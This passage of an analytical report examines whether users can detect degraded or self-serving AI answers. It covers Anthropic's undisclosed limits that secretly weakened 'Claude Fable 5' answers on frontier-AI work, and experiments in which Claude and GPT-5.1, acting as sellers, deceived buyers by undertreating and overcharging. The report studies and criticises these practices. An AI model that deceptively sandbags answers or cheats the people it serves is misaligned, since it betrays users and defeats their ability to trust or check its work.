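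Heavy users also know better what the assistant can normally do. Laurenzo's team gave Claude difficult programming work every day and could see whether it had read the relevant files. People attached to GPT-4o had no such test, but they knew its style well enough to notice when another model replied. Both changes were abrupt, as was the flattering GPT-4o update, so users could compare the new answers with ones from the week before.

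Even experienced users didn't necessarily notice the bug. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) realised from Anthropic's report that he spent more time in sessions he had left idle, which the bug affected, than in new ones. He had 11 such sessions open at the time. He concluded that the complaints were based on real problems, but he doesn't mention having noticed the forgetfulness himself.

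Some drops in quality may cause no public reaction. On 10 January 2026, while shortening the reasoning time for ChatGPT's faster settings, OpenAI accidentally also shortened it for the "Extended" setting, which people choose to get more reasoning. OpenAI restored the setting 25 days later, on 4 February, and doesn't say whether users or its own staff discovered the mistake.

A casual user could have spotted the Thai characters, and perhaps an answer that suddenly became colder, but would have had little chance of catching the rest. Someone who asks for a small program once a month has no recent answer for comparison, and if the program runs, they may never discover that Claude skipped a file it should have read. Dave Kennedy, the head of TrustedSec, warned that novice developers would miss such flaws and put them into working software. Even experts can miss them when nobody reads each answer.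 InfoQ quotes a Reddit commenter who said that in automated work a drop in quality may go unnoticed until three tasks later.

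## Claude Fable 5 and its hidden limits

In April 2026, Anthropic explained what had gone wrong with Claude Code and said that it never intentionally degrades its models. Less than seven weeks later, on 9 June, it released a model that it had set up to give some users weaker answers without telling them. This was deliberate, and Anthropic had announced it in writing.

### A paragraph on page 13

Claude Fable 5 has the same underlying weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. To make Fable 5 safe for the public, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request for risky subjects. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice, which made the fallback visible. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes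 Anthropic's launch post, in which the company said that more than 95 percent of sessions had no fallback.

Anthropic treated requests about building frontier AI models differently. It explained how in the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. The card was 319 pages long. The passage was on page 13, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) quotes the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

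The passage covered requests such as help with designing AI chips or with the software that trains large models across many computers. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards for these requests "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but less effectively. The card gave three examples of methods. Anthropic could modify the prompt that the model receives. It could apply steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which is extra training that adjusts only a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

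The passage Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* ends more reassuringly. Anthropic expected the limits to have little effect on anything except frontier model development, and promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully". It did not say how much weaker the limited answers would be.

Anthropic had disclosed the policy but did not tell users when it was applied. A researcher who had read page 13 knew that Fable might be holding back, but could not tell whether it had done so in a particular answer.

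### Readers found the limits by reading

Readers soon found the passage. In the Hacker News thread *System Card*, which opened at 4:58 p.m. on release day, one commenter praised Anthropic's safeguards because a user who triggered them still got roughly Opus 4.8. Someone else pasted in the paragraph about hidden limits 17 minutes later, 52 minutes after the thread opened. Willison says another reader of the card, Jonathon Ready, drew his attention to it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traces the backlash, which began within hours of the release, to that paragraph.

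Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* gives a different account, in which researchers noticed Fable quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model and the documentation did not mention it. If true, this would be an important example of people detecting hidden limits by using the model, but it is hard to believe because the documentation did mention the limits and specifically ruled out switching these requests to another model. Engadget may have confused the hidden limits with the visible fallback.

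The closest thing to independent detection is a post by the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*. The firm wrote that it was "already seeing" Fable's filters affect its work on running AI models on graphics chips. But the quoted post contains no examples, and the visible filters could have caused the effect. They were catching some very innocent requests that week. When Understanding AI's writer asked Fable "What is protein?", the filters downgraded the request to Opus 4.8. SemiAnalysis also wrote that Fable would secretly become less intelligent, which suggests that the firm already knew about the policy when it interpreted its results. In none of these accounts did a user notice weak answers before learning the reason for them.

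Readers can find a practice by reading about it only if the document stays the same. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) on 11 June to describe the new safeguards. It noted the change in a changelog and kept a short discussion of the first version, but it removed the original paragraph, whose exact wording survives because readers copied it.

### Could anyone have noticed from the answers?

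Users had very little time to detect the limits before they were widely discussed. They also had no earlier version of Fable to compare with, whereas the people who complained about Claude Code could remember how it had worked the month before. A user who got a mediocre answer about training a large model on Fable's first day would naturally conclude that Fable was mediocre at that subject.

The affected users would have encountered the limits much more often than the overall rate of 0.03 percent. If the affected organisations made up 0.1 percent of the total and each sent an average amount of traffic, about 30 percent of their requests would have received weakened answers. If they sent ten times the average, the share would be about 3 percent. A careful team could find a pattern at either rate.

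However, some of those teams would have had good reason to keep quiet. Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, so a rival that complained publicly would have been admitting that it broke them. An academic whose harmless work had triggered the limits by mistake could complain freely, but might have had only one or two odd answers as evidence.

Clumsier limits would probably have been easier to spot. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. It monitored these out of concern about apparent distress in the model, and found no increase in that distress with the version it launched. It doesn't report testing whether users could tell the difference.

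Professional testers had trouble even with the visible fallback. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. On a set of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam, Fable completed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled alone, while Opus 4.8 completed 15.8 percent. Although that gap is large, a tester can tell almost nothing from one failed task about which model failed it. By a standard statistical calculation, a tester who saw only passes and failures would need roughly 500 tasks from each model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. An expert who reads the answers closely could do better, but few customers send the same kind of difficult task hundreds of times.

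Even a user who did establish that something was wrong could not have located the cause from the answers. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves a simple version of this. A language model gives each possible next word w a probability, P(w). Suppose the operator wants the probabilities to be Q(w) instead. While the model is running, it can multiply each P(w) by Q(w)/P(w):

P(w) × Q(w)/P(w) = Q(w)

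This works as long as the model gives some probability to every word the operator wants. The output is identical to that of a different model that learned the probabilities Q(w) in training and runs without interference.

Two companies could each offer an assistant that recommends a savings account and names a partner bank in 60 percent of answers. The first company trains its model to do this. The second has a model that would name the bank 20 percent of the time, but at run time the company triples that probability and halves the probability of everything else, from 80 to 40 percent. If the bank's name is treated as a single word, a saver could ask either assistant a million times without learning which company had interfered with its model at run time.

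The proof concerns the source of a bias and doesn't rule out detecting the bias itself. Camargo lists several things that could expose a run-time change, including controlled comparisons and access to the company's systems. The most useful comparison for Fable would have been with Mythos 5, which has the same weights without the extra safeguards, but only Anthropic and its vetted partners had access to it.

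### Narrow and hidden, or broad and visible

In the card, Anthropic wrote that it limited this kind of work because it was worried about speeding up AI development in general and about helping others build powerful systems without adequate safeguards, though it was unsure how serious these risks were. Elsewhere in the card, it called the limits "competitive use safeguards". According to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*, Anthropic later described them as a national security measure to keep foreign adversaries from overtaking the United States in advanced chips and models.

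Anthropic's reason for hiding the limits was more practical. In a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly. Anthropic had therefore expected that hiding the limits would let it release Fable sooner and interfere with very few harmless requests.

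Honest researchers learn from a notice what happened, but so do people trying to evade the safeguard, and the company has to catch more requests to compensate. Mowshowitz thinks the hidden limits were the friendliest option that met Anthropic's requirements, judged only by the answers people received. A weakened Fable might still have given a better answer than Opus 4.8, but Anthropic published no comparison.

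| | Hidden limits | Visible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| What someone using Claude's apps gets | A weaker answer from Fable | An answer from Opus 4.8 |
| What that person learns | Nothing | Which model answered |
| What a developer using the programming interface gets | A weaker answer | By default, no answer and a reason for the refusal |
| Harmless requests affected | Very few, by Anthropic's account | More |

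Mowshowitz nevertheless considers the hidden limits a serious mistake, because they affect people who never trigger them. Anyone doing AI research now has a reason to wonder about every odd answer. He argues that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would be better than leaving 3 percent of requests, and perhaps half of all organisations, under suspicion. His figures are illustrative, but false alarms make the worry reasonable. If the limits affect three requests in 10,000, and users become suspicious of one ordinary answer in a hundred, they will suspect about 100 sound answers for every three weakened ones. Anthropic couldn't easily reassure them. Many people online insisted that the true rate must be well above 0.03 percent, and they had no way to check.

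Hidden limits also make a model harder to test. Fable's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from about 93 to 56 percent when the testing company Vals AI counted the model's open refusals as failures. The lower score is a poor measure of what Fable can do, but Vals AI knew why it had fallen and could publish both figures. If Fable had quietly given weaker answers instead, Vals AI would have had only a low score and would not have known the reason for it.

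Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, made the strongest version of the objection about trust on release day. He wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned", and that he could no longer rely on the best available model for his own work. He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for biology. Anthropic answered that doing this well takes time. But it announced the visible version the day after the release and warned that it might catch more harmless requests, so the main obstacle seems to have been how many false positives Anthropic was willing to accept.

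Lambert and others also suspected that the limits were meant to hamper competitors. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for its own frontier research. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he argued that if the danger is AI advancing too quickly, the leading company should stop using its top model for frontier research and let everyone else use it, because the frontier would then stay where it was. Anthropic could reply that it takes more precautions than those it wants to slow down. We would expect a company to exempt itself whether its motive was safety or commercial advantage, so the exemption doesn't show which mattered more. If the commercial motive was important, the weakened answers were self-serving as well as evasive.

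Mowshowitz also replies to the critics that every AI company suppresses some kinds of answers in ways that users can't see, mostly through training. That is a good reason not to single out Fable for holding back. But Anthropic had built a system to recognise particular customers' requests and weaken the answers without telling them. It told other customers when it handed their requests to Opus 4.8, so it evidently knew how to notify the first group too.

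### What the backlash cost Anthropic

On Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week. Mowshowitz rated the explanation only fair but gave Anthropic top marks for the speed of the reversal.

The measurable part of the punishment was public criticism, which Goldman reports came from people who often disagree with one another, including advocates of open models, AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, and a former Anthropic employee. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" supported the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. The accusation was damaging for a company that markets itself partly on its caution, and it came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially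 filed to sell shares to the public. It is unknown whether the planned share sale influenced the decision.

Goldman gives no figure for cancelled subscriptions or lost customers, and a fall in Fable's usage would be hard to interpret. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June, after an American export-control directive, and said it was working to restore it. During the suspension, people couldn't use Fable whether or not they still trusted it. Lambert wrote that the episode had motivated his colleagues who build open models. Anthropic might eventually lose some customers as a result, but his remark doesn't show how many have left.

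Anthropic also had little to give up. It kept the restriction on frontier development, although Willison would have preferred it to drop the restriction entirely. It lost only the advantages of secrecy, which by its own account were a faster launch and fewer false positives. In terms of the condition for deterrence, the gain g was small and the expected penalty had suddenly become large. The outcry might have achieved much less against a hidden practice that made a lot of money.

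Some critics stayed angry. In a note added on 11 June, Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore the trust that Anthropic had broken. Mowshowitz thought it was unreasonable to plan to hold the episode against Anthropic forever. Lasting anger makes a company more careful to avoid mistakes, but a company that expects no credit for correcting a mistake has less reason to correct it.

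The critics punished Anthropic for something it had chosen to disclose. If it had left out the paragraph, there might have been no outcry, or a much later one from a smaller group with weaker evidence. Another company could conclude from the episode that it should not covertly degrade answers, or that it should not disclose the practice.

### Promises about the model, and changes made while it runs

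Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, seemed to rule this out. According to the passage Forethought quotes, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response", which means deliberately giving a worse one.

Forethought calls the limits "plausibly" contrary to the constitution, which seems about right given the constitution's wording but too generous given its purpose. The constitution describes how Claude should act, so on a narrow reading it might not apply. Anthropic was doing the sandbagging by altering the model's internal calculations, and the model could have been doing its honest best with what remained. But this distinction makes no difference to users, who read a promise that the assistant will admit its shortcomings and then receive a deliberately weakened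 answer without any admission.

Forethought's larger concern is that a company can keep every promise about how it trains a model and still change the model's answers afterwards. It can train a model to be impartial, then add a classifier that makes the model favour a particular company or government on certain subjects. Such a change is quicker to introduce and withdraw than retraining, and much easier to hide. Once a company has built the tools, governments could also press it to use them, as they have pressed social media companies to promote or hide posts. Forethought presents these as possibilities and has no evidence that they are happening at any company.

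Its first remedy is a public pledge not to use undisclosed changes that degrade or alter answers for selected requests. The pledge would also have to require prominent disclosure of any such change, and a paragraph deep inside a system card wouldn't be enough. Its second remedy is to apply documents like the constitution to the whole system that answers the user, including the filters and instructions around the model. OpenAI's promise never to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity is narrower, since it doesn't cover steering vectors or fine-tuning.

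Users would find the answers just as hard to judge after a pledge, but an employee who discovered a secret limit could point to the broken promise and would have a stronger case for going public. That raises the risk for a company that was counting on users not to notice. Forethought itself describes the protection as "rather weak" and thinks outside verification should eventually follow.

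## Laboratory markets in which buyers cannot judge the expert

Restaurants stay fairly honest without a pledge like the one Forethought proposes, because they care about their reputations. Economists call a meal an experience good, meaning that buyers learn its quality by consuming it. Diners who have a bad meal can eat somewhere else next time, so a restaurant that cuts corners to save a little money loses customers later.

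The same calculation applies to a mechanic whose customers can find out what he did. Suppose a big repair costs him $600 and he charges $800, a small one costs him $200 and he charges $600, and customers need each equally often. Honest work earns him an average of $300 per visit. If he does the small repair on a car that needs the big one and bills for the big one, he makes an extra $400. If customers always notice and never return, he loses $300 for each future visit, so honesty earns him more if he could have expected at least two. That threshold rises to six visits if customers notice one time in four, and to 134 if they notice one time in a hundred.

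Whether customers notice depends on how he cheats. The three faults from the leaking-cooler example differ in how much they reveal, and so do their counterparts in an assistant's answers:

| Fault | The mechanic | The assistant | What the customer can tell afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | Repairs too little | Leaves out the best savings account | The driver sees that the car still leaks, but the saver sees nothing wrong |
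| Overtreatment | Repairs too much | Sells an unnecessary paid plan | Very little, since the car runs and the plan works |
| Overcharging | Bills for more than he did | Gives a cursory answer to someone paying for extended reasoning | Nothing, unless the customer can see what work was done |

### An experiment with 936 buyers and sellers

Dulleck et al. tested what keeps such sellers honest. They put 936 students into groups of four sellers and four buyers, who traded by computer for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer's problem was equally likely to be big or small, and only the seller could diagnose it. A successful repair was worth 10 points to the buyer. The small repair cost the seller 2 points and fixed only small problems, while the big repair cost 6 and fixed either kind. Sellers posted their prices first, and buyers then chose whether to trade or to stay out and collect 1.6 points.

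The researchers tested every combination of four conditions. Liability required the seller to fix the problem, and verifiability required the seller to bill for the repair actually done. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers and recall how each had treated them before. Competition let buyers choose among the four sellers instead of dealing with the one the computer picked.

| Rule for sellers | Reputation and competition | Buyers who traded | Undertreated when they needed the big repair | Share of possible gains achieved |
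|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neither | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| None | Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| None | Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| None | Both | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Verifiability | Neither | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Verifiability | Both | 93% | 36% | 46% |
| Liability | Neither | 82% | Impossible | 84% |
| Liability | Both | 98% | Impossible | 96% |

Liability made by far the biggest difference. Without any of the four conditions, buyers earned an average of 1.0 point per round, so they would have done better to stay out of the market. With liability alone, they earned 2.1. Sellers still overcharged in 75 percent of the cases where they could, but their two prices were usually close together, so this cost buyers little. Buyers paid somewhat more for the protection, 7.8 points per repair instead of 7.1.

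Letting buyers verify which repair they had received hardly helped on its own, because they still didn't know which one they needed. A notice that Opus 4.8 has answered in place of Fable has the same limitation. Competition lowered prices by about two points and brought in more buyers, but it didn't make sellers more honest.

With no rules in place, reputation increased trade and reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 percent, but sellers undertreated as often as before. As a result, only sellers earned more. Dulleck et al. suggest that buyers may have become too trusting because they could recognise sellers. But when buyers could see which repair they got, remember who had done it and go elsewhere, undertreatment fell from 60 to 36 percent, a statistically significant drop.

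Even without any of the four conditions, 27 percent of sellers gave every customer the right repair in all 16 rounds.

### Why reputation did so little

These buyers could tell from their points when a repair had failed, so they were better informed than most users of an assistant. In the markets without liability, reputation or competition, 57 percent traded again in the round after a successful repair, compared with 32 percent after an undertreatment. But buyers couldn't recognise sellers, so those who refused to trade after a failed repair punished whichever seller they met next. Similarly, someone who gives up on all assistants after one bad answer also punishes the honest ones.

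Recognising sellers may have helped less than it could have because cheating often went undetected. A seller who always did the small repair fixed half of all problems and looked honest to those customers. When the computer picked the seller, a buyer met each one only about four times in 16 rounds and needed the big repair in about two of those meetings. Reputation had a large effect in earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, where cheating always came to light. Dulleck et al. suggest that this difference may explain why reputation had less effect in their experiment.

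They also point out that each of their buyers knew only their own history with a seller. Huck and colleagues had found that seeing a seller's whole record made no difference, but buyers in that study learned something from every purchase. Sharing experiences should be more useful when each buyer learns little.

The experiment may also have understated the effect of reputation, because everyone knew which round was the last, whereas an operator that expects to stay in business has no known final round. A selfish seller has no reason to be honest in round 16, the last. If buyers expect that, honesty in round 15 earns the seller nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

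Some evidence suggests that public reputations work better outside the laboratory. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which online ratings improved customers' outcomes, but customers' own diagnoses of the fault did not. Ratings can only reflect what customers notice, though. The bookshop's buyers rated the plain assistant and the openly persuasive one equally, so averaging more of those ratings would not have revealed the difference.

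### When looking honest requires bad advice

Reputation can even make honest experts give worse advice. The economists Ely and Välimäki explain how in *Bad Reputation* (2003), using the example of a mechanic whose customers can see which repairs he has done but not which ones the cars needed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all cars need a new engine and the rest need a tune-up. Customers think there is a 10 percent chance that the mechanic is a crook who replaces every engine. An honest mechanic replaces only half of them, so each replacement makes customers a little more suspicious of him. The chance that he is a crook rises to 18 percent after one replacement, 31 percent after two in a row, and 47 percent after three. A single tune-up would prove him honest, because a crook never does one.

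Now suppose customers stay away for good once the chance passes 40 percent. An honest mechanic who has just replaced two engines gets a third car that needs a new engine. He would lose his business if he replaced it, so he keeps his customers by doing a useless tune-up instead.

The owner of that third car can predict that, whatever it needs, an honest mechanic will give it a tune-up and a crook will replace the engine. Neither is worth visiting, so she stays away after the second replacement. The second replacement would then ruin the mechanic, so he has a reason to avoid that one too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first, so the market can collapse even though the mechanic is probably honest.

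For this result to hold, the mechanic must care a great deal about future business. A wrong repair must also hurt customers more than a right one helps them. Otherwise, a mechanic who ignored the car's condition might still be worth a visit. Finally, each customer must come only once, and so have no reason to take a risk that would teach later customers about the mechanic. Once they all stay away, he can't win them back, because he has no cars to repair. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can be avoided if customers also have long-term interests.

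An operator could face a mild version of this problem. If journalists count how often its assistant recommends the paid plan, the operator may train the assistant never to recommend it, even to people who need it. People who have used the assistant for months are less likely to be misled by the count, because they have other evidence of whether its advice is good.

### Language models as the experts

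Erlei ran a single round of the repair game online, first with human sellers and then with Claude 3.5 Sonnet setting the prices and choosing the repairs. Claude's instructions were to maximise the seller's earnings. Buyers knew they were dealing with an AI but didn't know its instructions.

Buyers were right to be wary of Claude, which always did the small repair and billed for the big one when there was neither liability nor verifiability. Under the same conditions, about 70 percent of human sellers treated every buyer honestly. About 66 percent of buyers traded with a human seller, while 44 to 50 percent traded with Claude, depending on the example data it had received. With liability, 77 or 78 percent traded with either kind of seller.

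Cheating remained profitable even though many buyers noticed the danger and left, because those who stayed brought in enough to make up for the loss. Four sellers using Claude earned 1.2 to 6.0 points more in total than four human sellers, and their buyers earned 4.5 to 8.9 points less.

Buyers also treated prices as a sign of honesty, which usually works with human sellers but failed with Claude. Under verifiability, a seller who charges 4 points for the small repair and 8 for the big one makes a profit of 2 on either, and so gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. Claude set exactly these prices after seeing 300 records of how buyers chose among human sellers. About 67 percent of buyers traded with it, as many as with human sellers, but it gave all of them the small repair, regardless of which one they needed.

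In another experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions over to Claude and choose its objective, and most did. When buyers couldn't see the objective, 53 percent of them chose a Claude told to serve only the seller, probably because its prices were the lowest. When they could see it, only 11 percent did, and the share choosing a Claude told to maximise both sides' combined earnings rose from 20 to 58 percent. Total earnings rose from 52 to 74 percent of the maximum. This is good evidence that buyers will punish a self-serving expert once they can identify one.

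But buyers could trust the label only because the researcher had made sure it was true. Sellers also had a reason to prefer secrecy, because they earned the most (1.9 points each, compared with 1.5 under full disclosure) when Claude was always self-interested and buyers didn't know it.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, extended the game to 16 rounds and had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both the sellers and the buyers. At first, almost no buyers traded. Prices then fell, and from the fourth round nearly all buyers traded, although the sellers kept cheating. The buyers considered how low the prices were but ignored the incentives those prices gave the sellers.

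Letting buyers recognise sellers, so that reputations could form, raised the buyers' total earnings over the 16 rounds from $103 to $184 when the sellers had no stated objective. When the sellers had instructions to maximise their own earnings, it lowered the buyers' total from $160 to $55, less than the $102 that four buyers would have earned by never trading. Buyers could recognise a seller who had cheated them but kept going back for the low price.

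These models were playing a game with made-up repairs. Their instructions told them to act as participants and, in the versions without liability, said they had no legal duty to solve the buyer's problem. These instructions may have prompted some of the cheating, and an assistant giving real medical or financial advice might behave better. The GPT-5.1 results also come from only 15 simulated markets per version and measure a model's buying choices rather than people's.

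### What a count of bookings leaves out

An operator that wants to treat its customers well still has to find out whether it is doing so. Companies usually compare two versions of a product by showing them to different customers and counting sales. Liu (2026) points out in *TourMart* that, for a travel assistant, this test can't show whether sales rose because customers got a better match or because the assistant steered them.

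Suppose a company tests a new assistant on 1,000 travellers and earns $40 per booking. The figures are invented, and the last two columns show two things the new assistant might be doing.

| | Old assistant | New assistant finds better trips | New assistant oversells poor trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Commission | $4,000 | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Effect on the 20 extra customers | – | Each is $50 better off | Each is $50 worse off |

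The company sees the first two rows, which are identical for both new assistants. The third row differs by $2,000. If the company earns a $60 commission on the poor trips, overselling them brings in $5,200, and the test favours the assistant that harms its customers. Steering can also leave the number of bookings unchanged. If an assistant moves 30 of the original 100 customers to a worse hotel, it still records 100 bookings.

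Complaints and repeat bookings might eventually reveal the difference, but people rarely book big trips and may never learn which hotel they missed. Liu proposes a more direct test in which the same traveller considers the same trip twice, once after a sales message from an assistant that knows the commissions and once after a plain factual description. Any difference in how often travellers accept the trip must come from the message.

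Liu tried this on 143 pairs with AI models playing the travellers. The sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points with one model, a net gain of 11 bookings. With another, it raised acceptance by 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant until Liu added more cases. Liu had picked trips that the travellers were close to accepting or rejecting, so the effect across all trips would probably be smaller. Liu also used a formula to turn the models' impressions into decisions, with a fixed limit on the message's influence. Real travellers may be easier or harder to sway.

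The comparison alone also can't show that the message did harm, because a message that truthfully explains why a hotel suits a family with small children should raise bookings too. The operator needs a separate measure of how well the trip fits the traveller, which is easy to define in a simulation but hard to get from real customers.

### What could replace the buyer's judgement

Liability worked best in the laboratory, where the software enforced it perfectly. Outside the laboratory, someone has to prove that the service was inadequate. Dulleck et al. note that courts often can't tell whether a treatment worked, and that the result may depend partly on what the customer did. A saver who missed out on $60 would have to show that the assistant should have known about the better account, and would be unlikely to sue over that amount.

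Lange would avoid part of this difficulty by giving developers duties of loyalty and care like those of a trustee. A developer could breach these duties even if no user suffered a loss, for example by training an assistant to maximise engagement at users' expense. Enforcing them would require access to the developer's records of what it trained the assistant to do.

Liability can also distort advice. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave randomly chosen patients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments, in an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot attached warnings to 88 percent of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 95 percent of the time. Among patients offered the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87 percent, and the share who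 had tests rose by 2.7 points from 23 percent.

Chen and colleagues attribute the slant to developers' fear of lawsuits, since a company risks more by recommending the wrong drug than by suggesting an unnecessary test. This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI's published rules mention protecting the company from legal harm. But the experiment didn't vary liability, and warning patients about antibiotics may just be good medical advice.

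Outside audits don't depend on customers noticing anything. An auditor can ask an assistant the same question thousands of times, changing only the commission. Liu observes that European, American and Chinese rules forbid manipulating or deceiving customers but give no way to measure it, so auditors would first need an agreed standard for a good answer. They would also need to test the system customers use, because a company that can weaken its answers for selected users, as Anthropic did with Fable, could also give auditors better ones.

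Comparison services can compare interest rates and air fares, but the quality of legal advice is much harder to compare. A service must also list the options that the assistant left out, and it must not depend on commissions from the same banks and airlines, or its users will be no better off than with the assistant alone.

Informed buyers can protect other buyers only if the seller can't tell them apart or has to treat everyone alike. The hospital experiment also tested whether informed patients protect others. Some doctors saw a mixture of patients with and without access to the chatbot, and others saw only patients without it. Patients without access received the same care from both groups of doctors, so they gained nothing from the better-prepared patients. The doctors' habits also showed no lasting change after the experiment. But only half of the first group's patients had access, and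 17 percent of those used it, so about one in twelve arrived with the chatbot's advice. A larger share might have changed how the doctors treated everyone.

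## Advertising in ChatGPT: what people said and what they did

Most buyers in Erlei's laboratory market avoided a self-interested Claude once they could see whose interests it served. ChatGPT's users could also see a commercial interest after OpenAI began showing labelled advertisements beneath some answers in February 2026. Users can see from the label that an advertiser is paying OpenAI, but they can't tell whether the payment affected the answer above it.

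### From app suggestions to advertisements in 89 countries

Users complained about advertising in ChatGPT before OpenAI had officially introduced any. In early December 2025, paying subscribers posted about promotional messages for companies such as Peloton and Target (Ha, 2025, *OpenAI says it's turned off app suggestions that look like ads*). OpenAI maintained that these messages only recommended apps that run inside ChatGPT. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that any screenshots people had seen were "either not real or not ads" (Startup Daily, *Now you're hallucinating*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that "we fell short" and that OpenAI had switched the suggestions off while it improved the model's precision (TechRadar, *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT*).

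If OpenAI's account is right, the subscribers were wrong about the cause, like many who complained about Claude Code. But the suggestions did appear, and Chen's remark about precision implies that some were irrelevant. OpenAI reacted within days, though if the messages weren't advertisements, it gave up little by withdrawing them.

OpenAI went ahead with advertising despite the complaints, announcing its plans six weeks later. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* recalls that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once warned of a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy. Two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google had said it had no current plans for advertisements in its Gemini app, according to Goldman (2026) in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*.

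| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 16 January | Announced a test of advertisements |
| 9 February | Began the test with adults in the United States |
| 26 March | Called the early results encouraging and announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| 11 August | Reported launches in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea |
| 21 October | Announced 26 more countries, for a total of 89 |

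In August, OpenAI said that advertising was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. About 60,000 were active in early October, according to an analyst's estimate in AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*, so many had evidently stopped advertising.

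### Promises that users can check and one that they can't

The advertisements appear only on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription, which cost $8 a month in the United States when OpenAI announced the test. OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) to label all advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and never let them influence those answers. During the test, advertisements would appear at the bottom of answers, and OpenAI would show none to users it believed were under 18 and none near sensitive topics such as health or politics.

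OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company picks ads using the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to. Advertisers see totals such as views and clicks, but not conversations. Users can dismiss an ad or ask why they are seeing it. People on the free plan can also turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Microsoft also puts advertisements below the answer in its assistant, Copilot, and adds a sentence explaining how they relate to the conversation. Google allows advertisements above and below the AI summaries in its search engine and, in some countries, inside the summaries.

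Users can check an ad's label and position by looking at the screen, but one conversation isn't enough to check the more important promise that advertisers don't influence answers.

### What people said about advertisements

Ipsos surveyed Americans shortly before the test began. Its *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more* reports that 63 percent said advertisements would make them trust AI search results less, while 36 percent thought advertisements would simplify shopping. The survey covered 1,085 adults on 27 and 28 January, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points, according to EMARKETER's *Ads in AI Search Results Would Undermine Trust for a Majority* (2026).

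Most of these people had never seen ads in ChatGPT, so they were predicting how they would react. Only a little over half had ever used an AI chat program. Ipsos also describes OpenAI's plan as "putting paid placement in the ChatGPT responses", which sounds more like the Michigan chatbot, with products worked into its answers, than a labelled box underneath. People who pictured ads inside the answers had good reason to expect less trustworthy results.

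Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, tried to measure users' dislike of sponsored content in dollars. In June 2026, 1,999 American users of AI assistants each made six choices between pairs of hypothetical plans. The plans differed in price, in whether answers contained sponsored content, and in whether staff could read conversations or the company could train its models on them. Removing sponsored content raised a plan's chance of being chosen by 6.7 percentage points, about as much as cutting its price by $6.46 a month, while preventing staff from reading conversations was worth $11.20 a month.

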